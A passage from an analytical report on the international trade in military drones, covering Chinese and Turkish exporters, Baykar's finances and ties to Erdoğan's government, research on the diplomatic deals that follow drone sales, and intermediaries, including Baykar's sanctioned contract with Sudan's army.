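The tally for 17 countries adds up to 415 drones, although elsewhere the same study gives China's exports as "over 200". One figure may count orders and the other deliveries. Pakistan's total of 103 is the least certain, because its first order, in 2011, was for 50 and the total is hard to reach without 48 Wing Loong IIs that nobody has confirmed. Egypt's figure is lower than the 60 that Alden and colleagues give, but theirs includes 18 ASN-209s, a lighter model with a range of 200 km. Without those, the two figures match. The tally includes Laos (20 drones) and Myanmar (12), but Drone Wars UK does not list either as an operator of such aircraft.

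Chad is the latest country found to operate Chinese armed drones. *Chad Expands Its Fleet with Chinese CH-4 UAVs* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, reports that a video posted on 22 August 2026 shows at least four CH-4s and their ground equipment at Abéché, an air base from which they could watch the border with Sudan's Darfur region. Chad's government has not announced a purchase. Militarnyi has also published an official photograph of a CH-4 with missiles at a parade in Armenia. Drone Wars UK's November list includes neither the Chadian nor the Armenian CH-4s, so even a well-kept register can be months out of date.

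Other deliveries are better established. Photographs from January 2026 show CH-5s, CASC's larger successor to the CH-4, at Iraq's al-Asad air base, more than two years after reports named Iraq as the first customer. In Congo, three CH-4s appeared on video at a Kinshasa airport in June 2023, six months after the UN relaxed its arms embargo on the country, and more arrived in May 2024. Egypt reportedly signed for ten Chinese WJ-70s in December 2025. AVIC then brought its newer Wing Loong-10B to an Egyptian air show in September 2026, according to *Wing Loong-10B with diverse missiles at Egypt airshow* (Liang, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Saudi Arabia had ordered that model in 2024.

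Africa accounts for many of these recent sales. Small Wars Journal's *Africa’s Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) uses a dataset from Military Africa magazine that covers drone purchases since 1980. China supplied 20 countries with 587 of the 1,959 drones. These figures don't show who ends up flying the drones. For example, Chinese drones have reportedly reached Sudan through the UAE.

### Why they chose China

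The usual explanation for China's armed drone sales is that the United States would not sell its own. Washington exported armed drones only to its closest allies, citing the Missile Technology Control Regime, and countries that wanted them "only had one choice: China", the researcher Justin Bronk told The Wire China. Jordan fits this explanation. It was an American ally that could not buy American drones, and it bought six Chinese CH-4Bs.

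Writers often use the UAE as the example, but it fits less well. According to the Takshashila Institution, the UAE bought American Predators in 2013, found that the export version could not carry weapons, and turned to China in response. However, in the SIPRI data that Alden and colleagues reproduce, the UAE ordered its first 25 Wing Loongs in 2011. If that date is right, the UAE did not wait for an American refusal, though it may have expected one.

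Price also mattered. James Char, an expert on the Chinese military at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, credited both the American rules and China's "competitive" prices. A cheap aircraft also met most buyers' needs. Middle Eastern forces have flown MALE drones heavily against insurgents in places where little threatens the aircraft from the ground, so a slow drone with a modest payload is good enough (IISS, 2026).

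The evidence that China attaches few conditions to its drone sales is indirect because the contracts are secret. China never joined the MTCR, and Small Wars Journal describes its African sales as free of human rights conditions. When AFP asked a CASC engineer in 2018 to name the company's customers in some ten countries, he declined, saying some things "remain sensitive". The best evidence is the list of buyers, which includes Myanmar, Turkmenistan, Ethiopia and Congo, which received its CH-4s during a war.

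Analysts also see a political motive in China's drone exports. The Saudi package is the stronger evidence that Beijing ties drones to its wider relations with a buyer, as Turkey also does. Analysts also cite the fact that 14 of the 18 buyers the Takshashila Institution identifies belong to China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, but this is weak evidence because about 150 countries, a similar share of the world's states, have joined.

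### How Turkey overtook China

CNAS counted 47 armed-drone transfers by Turkey from 1995 to 2023, 34 by China, 12 by the United States and 8 by Iran, according to JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*. If CNAS defined armed drones the same way in both counts, about 18 of China's transfers and 45 of Turkey's date from 2018 or later. China was therefore still signing armed-drone deals about as often as when it led the market, and it lost the lead because Turkey's sales grew much faster.

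Several customers had trouble with Chinese drones. Two CH-4s crashed during evaluation flights in Algeria in 2013 and 2014. Jordan put its six CH-4s up for sale in 2019, citing their performance. Chinese media credited Iraq's CH-4s with at least 260 strikes on Islamic State, but by 2019 only one of more than ten was still operational, according to a US government report. Crashes and maintenance problems had grounded the rest.

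Yet the faults did not deter all these customers. Iraq later bought the CH-5, and Algeria ordered five CH-4s in 2017 after earlier deciding against the type. TB2s crash too, including one each in Burkina Faso and Somalia.

At least ten of the 18 buyers that the Takshashila Institution lists have since ordered or received Turkish armed drones. Indonesia may be replacing its CH-4s with Turkish Ankas, though Drone Wars UK thinks it could keep both. Most buyers seem to be adding a second supplier. Saudi Arabia ordered the Wing Loong-10B the year after it signed for the Akıncı, and Chad, which already had Turkish drones, has acquired Chinese ones.

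International defence analysts told Crisis Group that Chinese and Iranian drones are cheaper than the TB2 but less precise and less able to fly long missions at high altitude. A Turkish analyst said that the ratio of price to performance gave Turkey its edge. The published specifications don't support this comparison for China's larger models, since the Wing Loong II carries more than the TB2 and stays up at least as long. Reliability and maintenance explain Turkey's edge more convincingly, along with the quick delivery and favourable war coverage that CNAS cites. Turkey also removed China's main advantage, because governments that Washington had turned down could now buy from either country.

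### Ziyan's Blowfish

Ziyan's Blowfish is a small electric helicopter drone. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, Wu Xiaozhen, the company's overseas project director, told AFP that it could add an AK-47, a machine gun or "whatever the customer wants". Wu said that Abu Dhabi was already a customer and that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were in talks to buy the drone, according to Shephard Media's *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft*. Greg Allen, an American defence analyst, also wrote in a February 2019 CNAS paper that Ziyan was negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan.

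Ziyan showed a newer version, the A3, at the Moscow air show that summer. It weighed 38 kg and could carry 15 kg of weapons. In the body of Genty-Boudry's *MAKS 2019* (2019), a company spokesperson expects the military version to be starting its deployment with Emirati forces. The article's introduction and Air Recognition's *MAKS 2019* (2019) both describe the deployment as already under way, without citing any word from the UAE.

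Ziyan advertised that the A3 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including reconnaissance and precision strikes. UAS Vision's *China Negotiates Autonomous Gunships for Pakistan and Saudi Arabia* describes a group of Blowfish that, once ordered, attacks together on its own, then flies home and lands. It is unclear from the advertising whether the person giving the order chooses each target or only sends the group into an area to find its own. In the first case the software does little more than terminal guidance, while in the second it would select targets autonomously.

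At a conference on AI and national security in November 2019, the US Defense Secretary, Mark Esper, said the Chinese government was exporting some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East. He also said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for lethal strikes. Defense One's *SecDef* combined the two claims under the headline that China was exporting "killer robots" to the region, and gave the Blowfish as its example. Esper's claim about autonomy concerned what Chinese firms advertised, and the passages that Defense One quotes don't identify any company or delivery.

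Little has emerged since to support the stronger version. There is no public confirmation that Saudi Arabia or Pakistan bought the Blowfish, and no documented attack by one. This is only weak evidence against sales or attacks, because Drone Wars UK leaves out drones as light as the Blowfish, and the counts that do include small drones rely mainly on open sources. In 2024 Ziyan was promoting its A4 version for mapping and cargo (Macey, 2024, *Ziyan Unveils Next-Gen Multi-Purpose Unmanned Helicopter*). *ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations* (Hannam, 2026) describes an agreement for a UAE firm to support the Blowfish across the region. The agreement suggests that the drones have users there, or soon will, but Hannam names no military customer.

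The UAE's largest known order for unmanned helicopters went to the Emirati group Edge, which the defence ministry contracted for 168 of them in January 2026 (Binnie, 2026, *UMEX 2026*). The 2018 Abu Dhabi sale probably took place, since a company has little reason to invent a named government customer at a public show. Nobody has shown how many drones it involved, whether they were armed, or whether they had the autonomous functions in the brochure.

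Cobtec, another Chinese firm, said in January 2024 that a Dubai-based entity had acquired its long-range Sunflower 200 drone, but it did not name the buyer (Parakala and Kalra, 2024, *UMEX 2024*).

### What China could export next

Any forecast of China's next exports must be inferred from what its army is buying and what its firms advertise. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has studied 2,857 contract awards for military AI from 2023 and 2024, and thousands of the army's published requests for proposals. According to a summary, CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* also covers research into lethal drone swarms for fighting in cities with little human oversight. So the army wants these functions, but a request or a research project doesn't show that a working product exists, let alone one for export.

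Target recognition and terminal guidance for small drones are the most likely to spread first. In *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, Hosford (2026) found a small firm, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertising a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for a quadcopter meant for "AI visual strike". Hosford thinks the firm is probably looking for army contracts. A module like this is cheap and needs no special airframe, and the war in Ukraine has already created demand for it.

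Swarm control is a more distant prospect. CETC says that one person can control 96 of its drones, and its engineers claim on state television that the swarm can finish a mission with no signal, but the evidence for the swarm is a promotional video. CETC's joint venture in Saudi Arabia, which already makes drone components, would give it a ready route to a foreign buyer. Software that picks its own targets among buildings and civilians would probably come later still, because it is the hardest of these functions to make reliable.

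The delay between a new Chinese drone's development and its first foreign sale has varied. The UAE and Saudi Arabia ordered the Wing Loong II in 2017, the same year it was developed, according to Alden and colleagues. The CH-5 dates from 2015, but its first known foreign deployment came to light in 2026. Rich buyers with close ties to Beijing may get new functions almost as soon as the Chinese army does.

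Civilian firms could be even quicker, because they already have customers abroad. United Aircraft, a Shenzhen drone maker, took orders for 1,600 heavy-lift drones at the Dubai Airshow in November 2025, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Shenzhen's company secures orders for 1,600 drones in Dubai* (2025). The buyers, from the UAE, South Korea and elsewhere, want them for deliveries and farming.

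## Turkey's exports and the Bayraktar family's company

Unlike China's state-owned exporters, Turkey's main drone maker, Baykar, is a private, family-owned company. Its chairman is President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's son-in-law. Baykar can develop a new drone without a state order but needs permission from Erdoğan's government to export it.

### The company

Özdemir Bayraktar, an engineer, founded Baykar in 1984 to make car parts. The company began developing drones in the early 2000s. His sons now run it, Haluk as general manager and Selçuk, Erdoğan's son-in-law, as chairman. Five Turkish firms were among the world's 100 largest arms companies in 2024, and Baykar was the only one the state did not control, according to Bianet's *Five companies from Turkey ranked among world's highest-earning arms producers* (2025).

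But the state did much to create the industry. Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* traces its growth to Turkey's war with the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, and to foreign arms restrictions that began after Turkey's intervention in Cyprus in 1974. In 2004 the state procurement agency offered large contracts to private firms for the first time, and the firms that benefited are among the top drone makers today. Turkish forces began using the TB2 in 2014. By the end of 2023 Baykar had built more than 500 TB2s and employed over 3,600 people.

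Stein (2026) writes in *Low-tech cash cows and high-tech bottlenecks* that Baykar's business model is to sell a complete weapon system, drone and missile together, to almost any customer at a competitive price. Much of that system comes from state-controlled suppliers. Roketsan makes missiles for the drones, and Aselsan has helped equip the TB2 with cameras and other optics since Canada stopped supplying sensors for the drone in 2020.

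A sale also brings in money for years. Only Turkish companies make the small guided rockets that fit some Turkish drones, and customers depend on Turkey to maintain the optics. They also need Turkey for frequent upgrades to the AI-supported software that makes the weapons more precise, as Crisis Group reports.

Crews trained on one Turkish drone find it easier to move to another, which encourages repeat orders. Baykar's own figures fit this. In early 2026 the company reported agreements with 37 countries, 36 for the TB2 and 16 for the larger Akıncı. By those figures, at least 15 of the 16 Akıncı customers had also signed for the TB2.

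### Revenue and orders

Most of what outsiders know about Baykar's finances comes from the company's own statements. Baykar reported exports of $2.2 billion for 2025, which was 88 per cent of its total revenue of $2.5 billion, according to Daily Sabah. In August 2026 the company gave the same export figure but put the share at more than 90 per cent, in a statement carried by Anadolu Ajansı's *Baykar*. It may have left civilian income out of the second calculation, since $2.2 billion is 92 per cent of SIPRI's figure for the company's arms revenue.

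| Year | Exports, from Baykar | Share of Turkey's defence exports | Arms revenue, from SIPRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.8 billion | a third | $2.17 billion |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | a quarter | $1.90 billion |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | just over a fifth | $2.38 billion |

SIPRI (2025) ranked Baykar 73rd in the world for 2024 and estimated that its arms revenue had fallen by 12 per cent. SIPRI attributed the previous two years of growth to Ukraine's exceptional demand for the TB2 early in the war. It also estimated that 95 per cent of Baykar's arms revenue came from exports. That works out at $1.8 billion, the same figure the company gives, but the match is only limited confirmation because SIPRI relies partly on what companies report.

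*Five Turkish defense firms make SIPRI's global Top 100* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that SIPRI ranks Baykar 68th for 2025 and estimates that its arms revenue rose 12 per cent. The rise looks more like 25 per cent in dollars. SIPRI's percentages are in real terms, and high Turkish inflation can make the two figures differ widely. Baykar only kept pace with its region, since arms companies across the Middle East also grew by 12 per cent (Lopes da Silva 2026, *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025*).

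Baykar's share of Turkish defence exports has fallen because other firms have grown faster. It was the country's largest defence exporter from 2021 to 2024 and came second in 2025. Arca, an ammunition maker that first entered SIPRI's ranking in 2025, earned $3 billion from arms, more than Baykar. According to Stein, many of the Turkish defence industry's main moneymakers have been artillery shells, fuses and explosives, despite the attention drones get.

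Akıncı orders should keep Baykar's revenue up for some years. Countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East have spent a combined $6.81 billion on 218 of the drones, according to Shephard's *Akinci*. That comes to about $31 million each, which presumably includes weapons, ground stations, training and some local industrial work. Baykar's exports of all products from 2023 to 2025 came to only $5.8 billion, so much of the $6.81 billion must be for aircraft that Baykar has yet to deliver, or for work that does not appear in its export figures.

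### How a sale passes through the state

Baykar usually negotiates the number of aircraft, the weapons, the training and the price with the buyer's defence ministry or armed forces. Much of the marketing comes from combat footage. A Turkish industry representative told Crisis Group, referring to videos of TB2s hitting Russian tanks in 2022, that "no fancy PR campaign could have had that impact".

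The Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB), which reports to Erdoğan, buys weapons for Turkey's forces and promotes Turkish arms abroad. At an arms fair in Baku in September 2026, Turkey and Azerbaijan signed contracts and memoranda of understanding worth more than $500 million, with Baykar among four Turkish suppliers, according to Haberler's *Türkiye, Azerbaycan'la 500 milyon doları aşan savunma sanayisi anlaşmaları imzaladı* (2026). The memoranda included in that total are usually not firm orders. The head of the SSB, Haluk Görgün, announced the contracts and credited the leadership of the two presidents, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Azerbaycan'a 14 Hürkuş-II tedariki için sözleşme imzalandı*.

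Baykar then needs an export licence from the defence ministry. In a 2024 interview, the SSB's deputy head, Mustafa Murat Şeker, said the defence and foreign ministries check whether a sale is appropriate and whether it would transfer sensitive technology. The buyer also signs an end-use agreement. Şeker said exported drones carry GPS trackers, so Turkey can see if a buyer moves one from its approved location or passes it on. İsmail Demir, who led the SSB before Görgün, has spoken of a "kill switch" that would stop buyers from using the drones against Turkey. These officials have an interest in making the controls sound strong, and their statements do not show that Turkey has ever switched off a drone.

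Erdoğan's diplomacy can come at the start or the end of a drone sale. He visited Nigeria in 2021, when the two countries announced new weapons and trade deals, and a year later Turkey announced that Nigeria had bought TB2s. In Libya, the government in Tripoli offered concessions on offshore oil and gas in 2019, when it was losing ground to Khalifa Haftar's forces. Turkey rushed it TB2s, pilots, training and electronic warfare equipment.

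After delivery, Turkish company staff may stay in the buyer's country for a year or more to train crews. Makers also learn from these deployments how their drones cope with unfamiliar heat, humidity and terrain, and use the results in later versions.

### The family and the government

The argument for family ownership is mostly about speed and risk. Two brothers can commit their company to a new aircraft without waiting for a ministry to write a requirement or for outside shareholders to agree. Baykar describes its projects as entirely self-financed, and by its own count exports have supplied 83 per cent of its revenue since 2003. The K2 attack drone had no announced buyer months after its April 2026 demonstration, so the company has probably paid for most of the development itself, and the family rather than the taxpayer would bear the loss if the drone fails to sell.

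But some of Turkey's state-controlled arms makers have also grown quickly. In 2025 arms revenue rose by 39 per cent at Roketsan and 11 per cent at Aselsan, compared with 12 per cent at Baykar. It fell slightly at Turkish Aerospace Industries (TAI), which makes the Anka. These mixed results make it hard to attribute Baykar's growth to private ownership.

Calling Baykar "self-financed" also leaves out the state's role. The company may well pay for its own designs, but the state opened the market in 2004, controls key suppliers and used the TB2 in the wars that made it famous. Reuters has credited 20 years of state investment with making Turkey a leading exporter, according to Azadlıq Radiosu's *Türkiyə dron və hərbi texnika ixracını artırır*. That investment went into the whole industry and is not evidence that Baykar received subsidies.

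The main objection to the arrangement is that Erdoğan's government approves sales that enrich his son-in-law, Selçuk Bayraktar. Selçuk paid 2.99 billion lira in income tax, more than anyone else in Turkey, and his brother Haluk came second with 2.5 billion, according to a list cited in the company's August 2026 statement. Together they paid more than $100 million. Refusing an export licence would cost the president's relatives money, and approving one can commit Turkey to a side in another country's war, as with Baykar's contract to arm Sudan's military during the civil war there.

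The influence can also run from the company to the government. Haluk Bayraktar has ruled out selling drones to India, saying that Baykar would not profit from arming both sides of a conflict and sells only to "brotherly" nations. This fits Turkey's friendship with Pakistan, but it means a businessman is announcing what sounds like foreign policy. The refusal also qualifies Stein's description of Baykar as a firm that sells to almost anyone.

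Baykar answers its critics by pointing to what Turkey gains. It stresses that it is the world's largest exporter of armed drones, that it funds itself and that the Bayraktar brothers top the country's list of taxpayers. The taxes show that the public shares in the profits, but not whether officials would feel free to refuse a licence to the president's son-in-law.

Erdoğan's diplomacy has helped firms outside the family as well. Tunisia bought TAI's Ankas, Algeria ordered two TAI models, and Nigeria bought small Songar drones from Asisguard. The UAE and Saudi Arabia signed with Baykar in 2022 and 2023, as Ankara was repairing relations with both. This pattern could come from a government using a successful firm for its diplomacy or from one favouring a relative. To tell which, outsiders would need to know which licences the government has refused and on what terms Baykar gets its contracts.

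### Deals that follow a drone sale

In *Diplomatic Drones?*, published in the European Journal of International Security in 2026, Rutgers University political scientists Michael Boyle and Wojtek Wolfe test how systematically exporters use drones to build wider relationships. According to a summary in India's World, they used SIPRI's records of military drone transfers between 2001 and 2023, leaving out loitering munitions, commercial drones and the lightest military models. Five countries accounted for 275 of the 294 transfers: Israel (101), the United States (82), Turkey (42), China (39) and Iran (11).

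For each transfer, Boyle and Wolfe recorded whether the same seller also supplied the buyer with radars, crewed aircraft, electronic warfare equipment or counter-drone systems, at the same time or within three years. They did the same for agreements on training, joint operations and joint investment. Each answer is yes or no, so a small contract counts as much as a large one. A follow-on deal counts even if the seller and buyer negotiated it separately from the drones.

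| Follow-on deal within three years | Turkey (42 sales) | China (39 sales) |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic warfare equipment | 83% (35) | 51% (20) |
| Counter-drone systems | 100% (42) | 85% (see below) |
| Joint investment or production | 38% (16) | 15% (6) |

The numbers of sales in brackets are calculated from the percentages. China's figure for counter-drone systems, 85.2 per cent, does not correspond to any whole number out of 39 and may be an error. Boyle and Wolfe also report training agreements after 24 per cent of Turkey's sales. They are inconsistent about Chinese training, writing in one place that China has concluded no training agreements and in another that it trains foreign pilots.

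The gaps between Turkey and China in electronic warfare and joint investment are probably too large to be chance. But the 42 Turkish drone sales went to only 30 countries, so a single electronic warfare contract can be counted more than once. Boyle and Wolfe also ran 35 models that control for the buyer's military budget and whether it is a democracy, and the result they highlight for Turkey is training. Eight of the models gave significant results, where chance alone would produce about two.

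Boyle and Wolfe do not claim that the drone sales caused the other deals. Countries that are already growing closer may buy drones and radios from each other for the same reason. Boyle and Wolfe tried to account for this by checking whether a defence agreement existed before each sale, but their data on agreements end in 2010, so for later sales they had to use whether one existed in 2010. Turkey's armed-drone exports took off about ten years after that, so the check does little to rule out ties that predate the sales as the explanation for Turkey's results.

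They conclude that Turkey and China both seek influence over their buyers, whereas Israel mostly seeks profit. Their case study of Pakistan suggests how limited that influence can be. Pakistan had bought Chinese drones since 2011 and had to keep ordering Chinese missiles for its CH-4s, despite the missiles' high failure rate. It still bought Turkish TB2s in 2021 and Akıncıs in 2022. Turkey followed up with electronic warfare equipment, counter-drone systems and training, but Pakistan could switch suppliers again.

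### Cheaper weapons

Turkish firms are also moving into weapons that armies use up by the thousand. Baykar had been known mainly for reusable aircraft. At an Istanbul arms fair in May 2026, it showed the K2 publicly for the first time, alongside two loitering munitions, the Mızrak and the Sivrisinek, according to Gazete Vatan's *Baykar SAHA EXPO 2026’da geleceğin teknolojilerini sergileyecek* (2026).

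Other Turkish firms entered this market earlier. STM, whose Kargu-2 turned up in Libya, has sold the Kargu and the Alpagu, a small fixed-wing loitering munition, to a country in both the EU and NATO. The sale fits Stein's view that Turkey will struggle to sell advanced aircraft in Europe, where governments prefer to buy from their own industries, but has clear advantages in drones and small missiles.

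Skydagger, another Turkish firm, has exported its attack drones to more than 30 countries, according to *Türk şirketten 30'dan fazla ülkeye dron ihracatı başarısı* (Yıldırım, 2026), a report for Turkey's state news agency that does not name the buyers. In November 2026 the firm showed its products in Bamako, the capital of Mali, at a fair that Mali's defence ministry organised with a Turkish company. Its ten-inch FPV drone carries a 3 kg warhead up to 10 km. The Toyca 05, a fixed-wing model launched by catapult, carries 5 kg up to 70 km, far enough to hit supply lines well behind a front. If the count is right, this little-known firm has sold to nearly as many countries as Baykar, though its orders may be very small.

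The largest known Turkish order for such weapons is Pasifik Teknoloji's deal with Pakistan, which covers 100,000 FPV drones. At the illustrative price of $400 used earlier for an unguided FPV drone, the order would cost $40 million, as much as eight TB2s without their weapons or ground stations. Ukraine's forces would use 100,000 FPV drones in about two weeks, but for Pakistan, which is not fighting a war on that scale, they would be a large stockpile. The 100,000 figure does not show how many drones Pasifik has delivered or whether Pakistan has committed to taking all of them.

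It is unclear how much AI these cheap weapons contain, beyond what STM and Baykar advertise for the Kargu and the Sivrisinek. Yıldırım lists quick set-up, ease of use and a jam-resistant radio link as the selling points of Skydagger's FPV drone, and does not mention target recognition.

An army that buys plain FPV drones can later add the cheap guidance modules that Ukrainian and Chinese firms offer. Turkey's government can decide who gets the airframes, but it would have little say over software the buyer installs afterwards.

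### Building drones with the buyer

In co-production, the buyer's country assembles or makes the weapon. The buyer gains jobs, skills and a local source of spare parts, and the seller wins orders that might otherwise go elsewhere. The work can range from assembling imported kits to making engines and sensors, and governments seldom disclose which kind of work they have agreed to.

Before its 2023 deal with Baykar, Saudi Arabia bought and co-produced another Turkish drone, the Karayel-SU, and reportedly lost several in Yemen. The Baykar deal also includes co-production, but Crisis Group found that the two sides had not disclosed the details. Shephard contrasts the "billion-dollar industrial partnerships" behind Akıncı sales in the Middle East with quick off-the-shelf deliveries in Africa. Poorer buyers already fighting insurgents tend to want finished aircraft soon, and they remain dependent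 on Turkey for repairs and ammunition.

The UAE reportedly planned to buy 120 TB2s under its 2022 deal, one of the largest single orders for Turkish drones. The following year, after several years of political disputes, Turkey and the UAE signed dozens of defence-industry agreements (Bekdil, 2023, *Turkey, UAE strengthen defense industry ties with dozens of deals*). Edge, the Emirati state arms group, has also agreed with Baykar to fit its own guided weapons to the TB2. Turkey therefore loses some of the repeat business that makes a drone sale profitable, and some of the leverage it would have as the only source of ammunition.

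Pakistan's arrangement goes further because it includes the joint design of the Sivrisinek. Boyle and Wolfe report that Turkey is also helping a Pakistani technology park near Rawalpindi build warheads for drones that Pakistan bought from Turkey. A country that has helped design a weapon and can make its own warheads is much less vulnerable if Turkey stops supplying it.

Spain is buying a Turkish jet trainer, the Hürjet, on condition that 60 per cent of the work stays in Spain, with Spanish avionics and maintenance. Stein explains that Spain and Airbus insisted on this because they will not rely on Turkey for repairs or upgrades. The Hürjet is not a drone, but drone buyers with enough money can ask for the same terms.

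Baykar is seeking partners in Europe too. It bought the Italian aircraft maker Piaggio Aerospace in 2025 and has a joint venture with Italy's largest arms company, Leonardo. At an industry forum during NATO's July 2026 summit, Haluk Bayraktar argued that allies could build up their drone forces faster through partnerships, according to Güneş's *Bir yıllık ihracatımız artık bir haftalık oldu* (2026). Production inside the EU would help Baykar sell to governments that prefer European suppliers.

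Turkey's suppliers may limit how quickly it can share production. Stein writes that a single company, often state-owned or recently formed, may be the only source of a component, and that high-precision work such as making jet engines is a bottleneck. An assembly line in Saudi Arabia would face the same constraint if it depended on the same few Turkish factories for parts. Until local firms can make those parts, Ankara can slow or stop production abroad by withholding shipments.

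## Brokers, local agents and states that pass weapons on

Many exported weapons reach their users through an intermediary, such as a broker, an agent, a trading company or another state. Most intermediaries do ordinary commercial work, but some hide a buyer whom others would refuse, or pass a weapon to a force that the maker's government never agreed to supply. There are documented examples of both in Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023.

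### What an intermediary does

For a fee or a margin on the price, an intermediary can tell a maker entering a new market which officers and officials decide on purchases. It can arrange credit or accept another form of payment when the buyer is short of cash. It can also charter the aircraft, complete the customs and licence forms, and stock spare parts after delivery.

An intermediary can also put a different name on the paperwork. C4ADS (2025), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, found that a Sudanese cable company, Giad Elsewedy Cables, imported about 85 tonnes of brass cups, the raw form of cartridge cases, from an Indian metals firm in August 2023. Sudan's army part-owns the company through other firms, and the company's Egyptian partner reported that the factory did not operate that year. C4ADS concludes that the cups probably went into army ammunition. Indian records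 show another 62 tonnes of cups leaving for the company in October, and Sudanese records show it importing 65.6 tonnes of "wooden pallets" about two weeks later. C4ADS cannot prove that these were the same cargo.

Intermediaries also help governments avoid blame. A government that supplies weapons to a war through a third party can deny having sent them, and the denial may be literally true.

### Four kinds of intermediary

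Local agents and brokers arrange sales without owning the goods. They may work for the maker, the buyer or both. Kharon, a sanctions research company, describes a man with Ukrainian and Sudanese citizenship at the centre of a network that began moving dual-use technology from Ukraine to Sudan before the war. The US Treasury sanctioned him in January 2025.

Trading companies buy weapons and resell them. China's state groups export through their own trading companies, such as ALIT and CATIC. On the buying side, the Emirati firm International Golden Group is the main distributor of the Chinese AH-4 howitzer, according to Yale University researchers cited by Sudan Tribune. The firm now belongs to Edge, the Emirati state arms group, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. A manufacturer that sells to a trading company may know the final user only from the end-user certificate.

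Some armies buy through their own companies. Sudan's army uses Defense Industries System, which C4ADS calls its procurement arm and Sudan's largest defence enterprise, with an estimated $2 billion in revenue from its subsidiaries. The company can sign contracts like any other, and its subsidiaries have names that a foreign supplier would not connect with the army.

A state can also be an intermediary, buying weapons for its own forces and then passing them to someone else. The paperwork for the original sale is genuine, because a defence ministry did buy the weapons and take delivery. This kind of intermediary is the hardest for the maker's government to detect when it decides on the licence.

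### Agents who work in the open

The Emirati firm AxisNova Technology has agreed to support Ziyan's Blowfish drones in the Middle East for ten years, with full responsibility for technical support, after-sales service and "regional operational management". Hannam reports that Ziyan presents this as a move away from simply selling drones there and as a base for expanding into other markets.

The agreement changes who makes decisions after delivery, though nothing about it suggests wrongdoing. China can license a Blowfish for export to the UAE, but if AxisNova later sends parts or technicians to a customer in another country, the Emirati authorities are best placed to check that customer.

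The Turkish firm The Peak Defense organised the Bamako arms fair at which Skydagger showed its FPV drones. Its partner was Mali's defence ministry, which was both the host and an obvious customer. A fair organiser puts sellers in touch with buyers and need never own or ship a weapon, so export licensing doesn't cover its work. The Turkish government's first chance to object comes when an exhibitor applies to ship something to Mali.

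### Baykar's contract with Sudan's army

The best-documented case of a sale through a buyer's own company is Baykar's secret arming of Sudan's military, which has been fighting its former ally, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The Washington Post revealed it in March 2025, drawing on leaked contracts, messages and financial records.

*Turkish defence firm accused of violating sanctions with Sudan weapons supplies* (Fisayo-Bambi, 2025) describes a contract dated 16 November 2023 between Baykar and the Sudanese company Defense Industries System, whose director-general, Mirghani Idris Suleiman, signed it. Baykar was to supply six TB2s, three ground control stations and 600 warheads for €110.7 million (about $120 million). It was also to send 48 employees with the equipment and offered technical support inside Sudan. The United States had sanctioned Defense Industries System on 1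 June 2023, more than five months before the contract.

The price comes to $20 million per aircraft, about a quarter more than Croatia paid for each of its six TB2s. The large number of warheads, 100 per drone, may explain the difference.

The first weapons arrived by air at Port Sudan in August 2024. Messages that the Post authenticated point to another delivery on 15 September and more in October and November. On 9 September, Sudanese officials told Baykar's representatives that Turkey had become their biggest supporter, according to an internal Baykar memo.

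Other accounts give different figures and dates. Turkish Minute's *Turkey's Baykar sent $120 mln in drones and missiles to Sudanese army* says that "at least eight" TB2s were delivered in 2023. The contract was for six, so Baykar may have delivered more than it first agreed to. The 2023 date is almost certainly that of the contract, mistaken for the delivery date. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Türkiye's Balancing Act on Sudan* says the drones arrived between August and November 2023, which would mean that most of them arrived before the contract was signed.

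Turkish Minute also reports that the shipments went through intermediaries, which it does not name. It says Sudanese officials may have offered Turkish companies access to gold and copper mines in return for military support, but the documents only suggest this offer and do not show that any Turkish company accepted it.

Baykar had not commented publicly on the alleged sales when Turkish Minute summarised the investigation. Turkey's government has denied delivering drones directly, as researchers at the London think tank Chatham House noted in May 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Defence companies in the Sahel*. That denial does not rule out deliveries through a third party. When asked in early 2025 about Iranian and Ukrainian weapons, the Sudanese army's foreign minister claimed a right to buy from anyone willing to sell.

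### After the contract became public

The supply continued after it was exposed. John Nomikos, who heads a research institute in Athens, writes in *NATO's Europeans Should Tell Turkey to Stop Arming Sudan* (2026) that Sudan's army received Baykar's larger Akıncı and Turkish air-defence missiles, and that chartered cargo flights carried military freight from Istanbul to Port Sudan into early 2026. In May 2025 an RSF attack on the city reportedly wounded Turkish trainers. Janes had verified three Akıncı crashes in Sudan by September 2025, according to *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (Zaidan, 2026).

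Turkey's dealings with Sudan's military are also no longer secret. Erdoğan received Sudan's military ruler, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, in Ankara on 2 June 2026 and announced closer defence cooperation. On 17 August a senior Sudanese general held talks with Turkey's defence minister and its military chief, and Baykar's Haluk Bayraktar attended, according to allAfrica's *Soudan* (2026).

Nomikos concedes that Ankara has an argument, since Burhan's army represents the internationally recognised state, governments have a right to buy arms, and the RSF carried out the mass killings in El Fasher. But he says the argument would be stronger if Turkey had supplied the drones openly, with licences and end-use controls. The 2026 meetings address only his point about openness, not what conditions, if any, Turkey attached to the drones. The UN has also attributed strikes on civilians to the army's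 foreign-supplied drones.

A UN fact-finding mission on Sudan identified remains of the YIHA III, a drone that could have come from either Turkey or Pakistan. The two countries developed it jointly, and Baykar shows it as the Sivrisinek. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), which carries an investigation by the Sudanese outlet Ayin, gives Port Sudan as the drone's supply route but does not establish who shipped it. Joint development gives a buyer a second possible seller and lets each government attribute a shipment to the other.

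### Arca Defense and the other side

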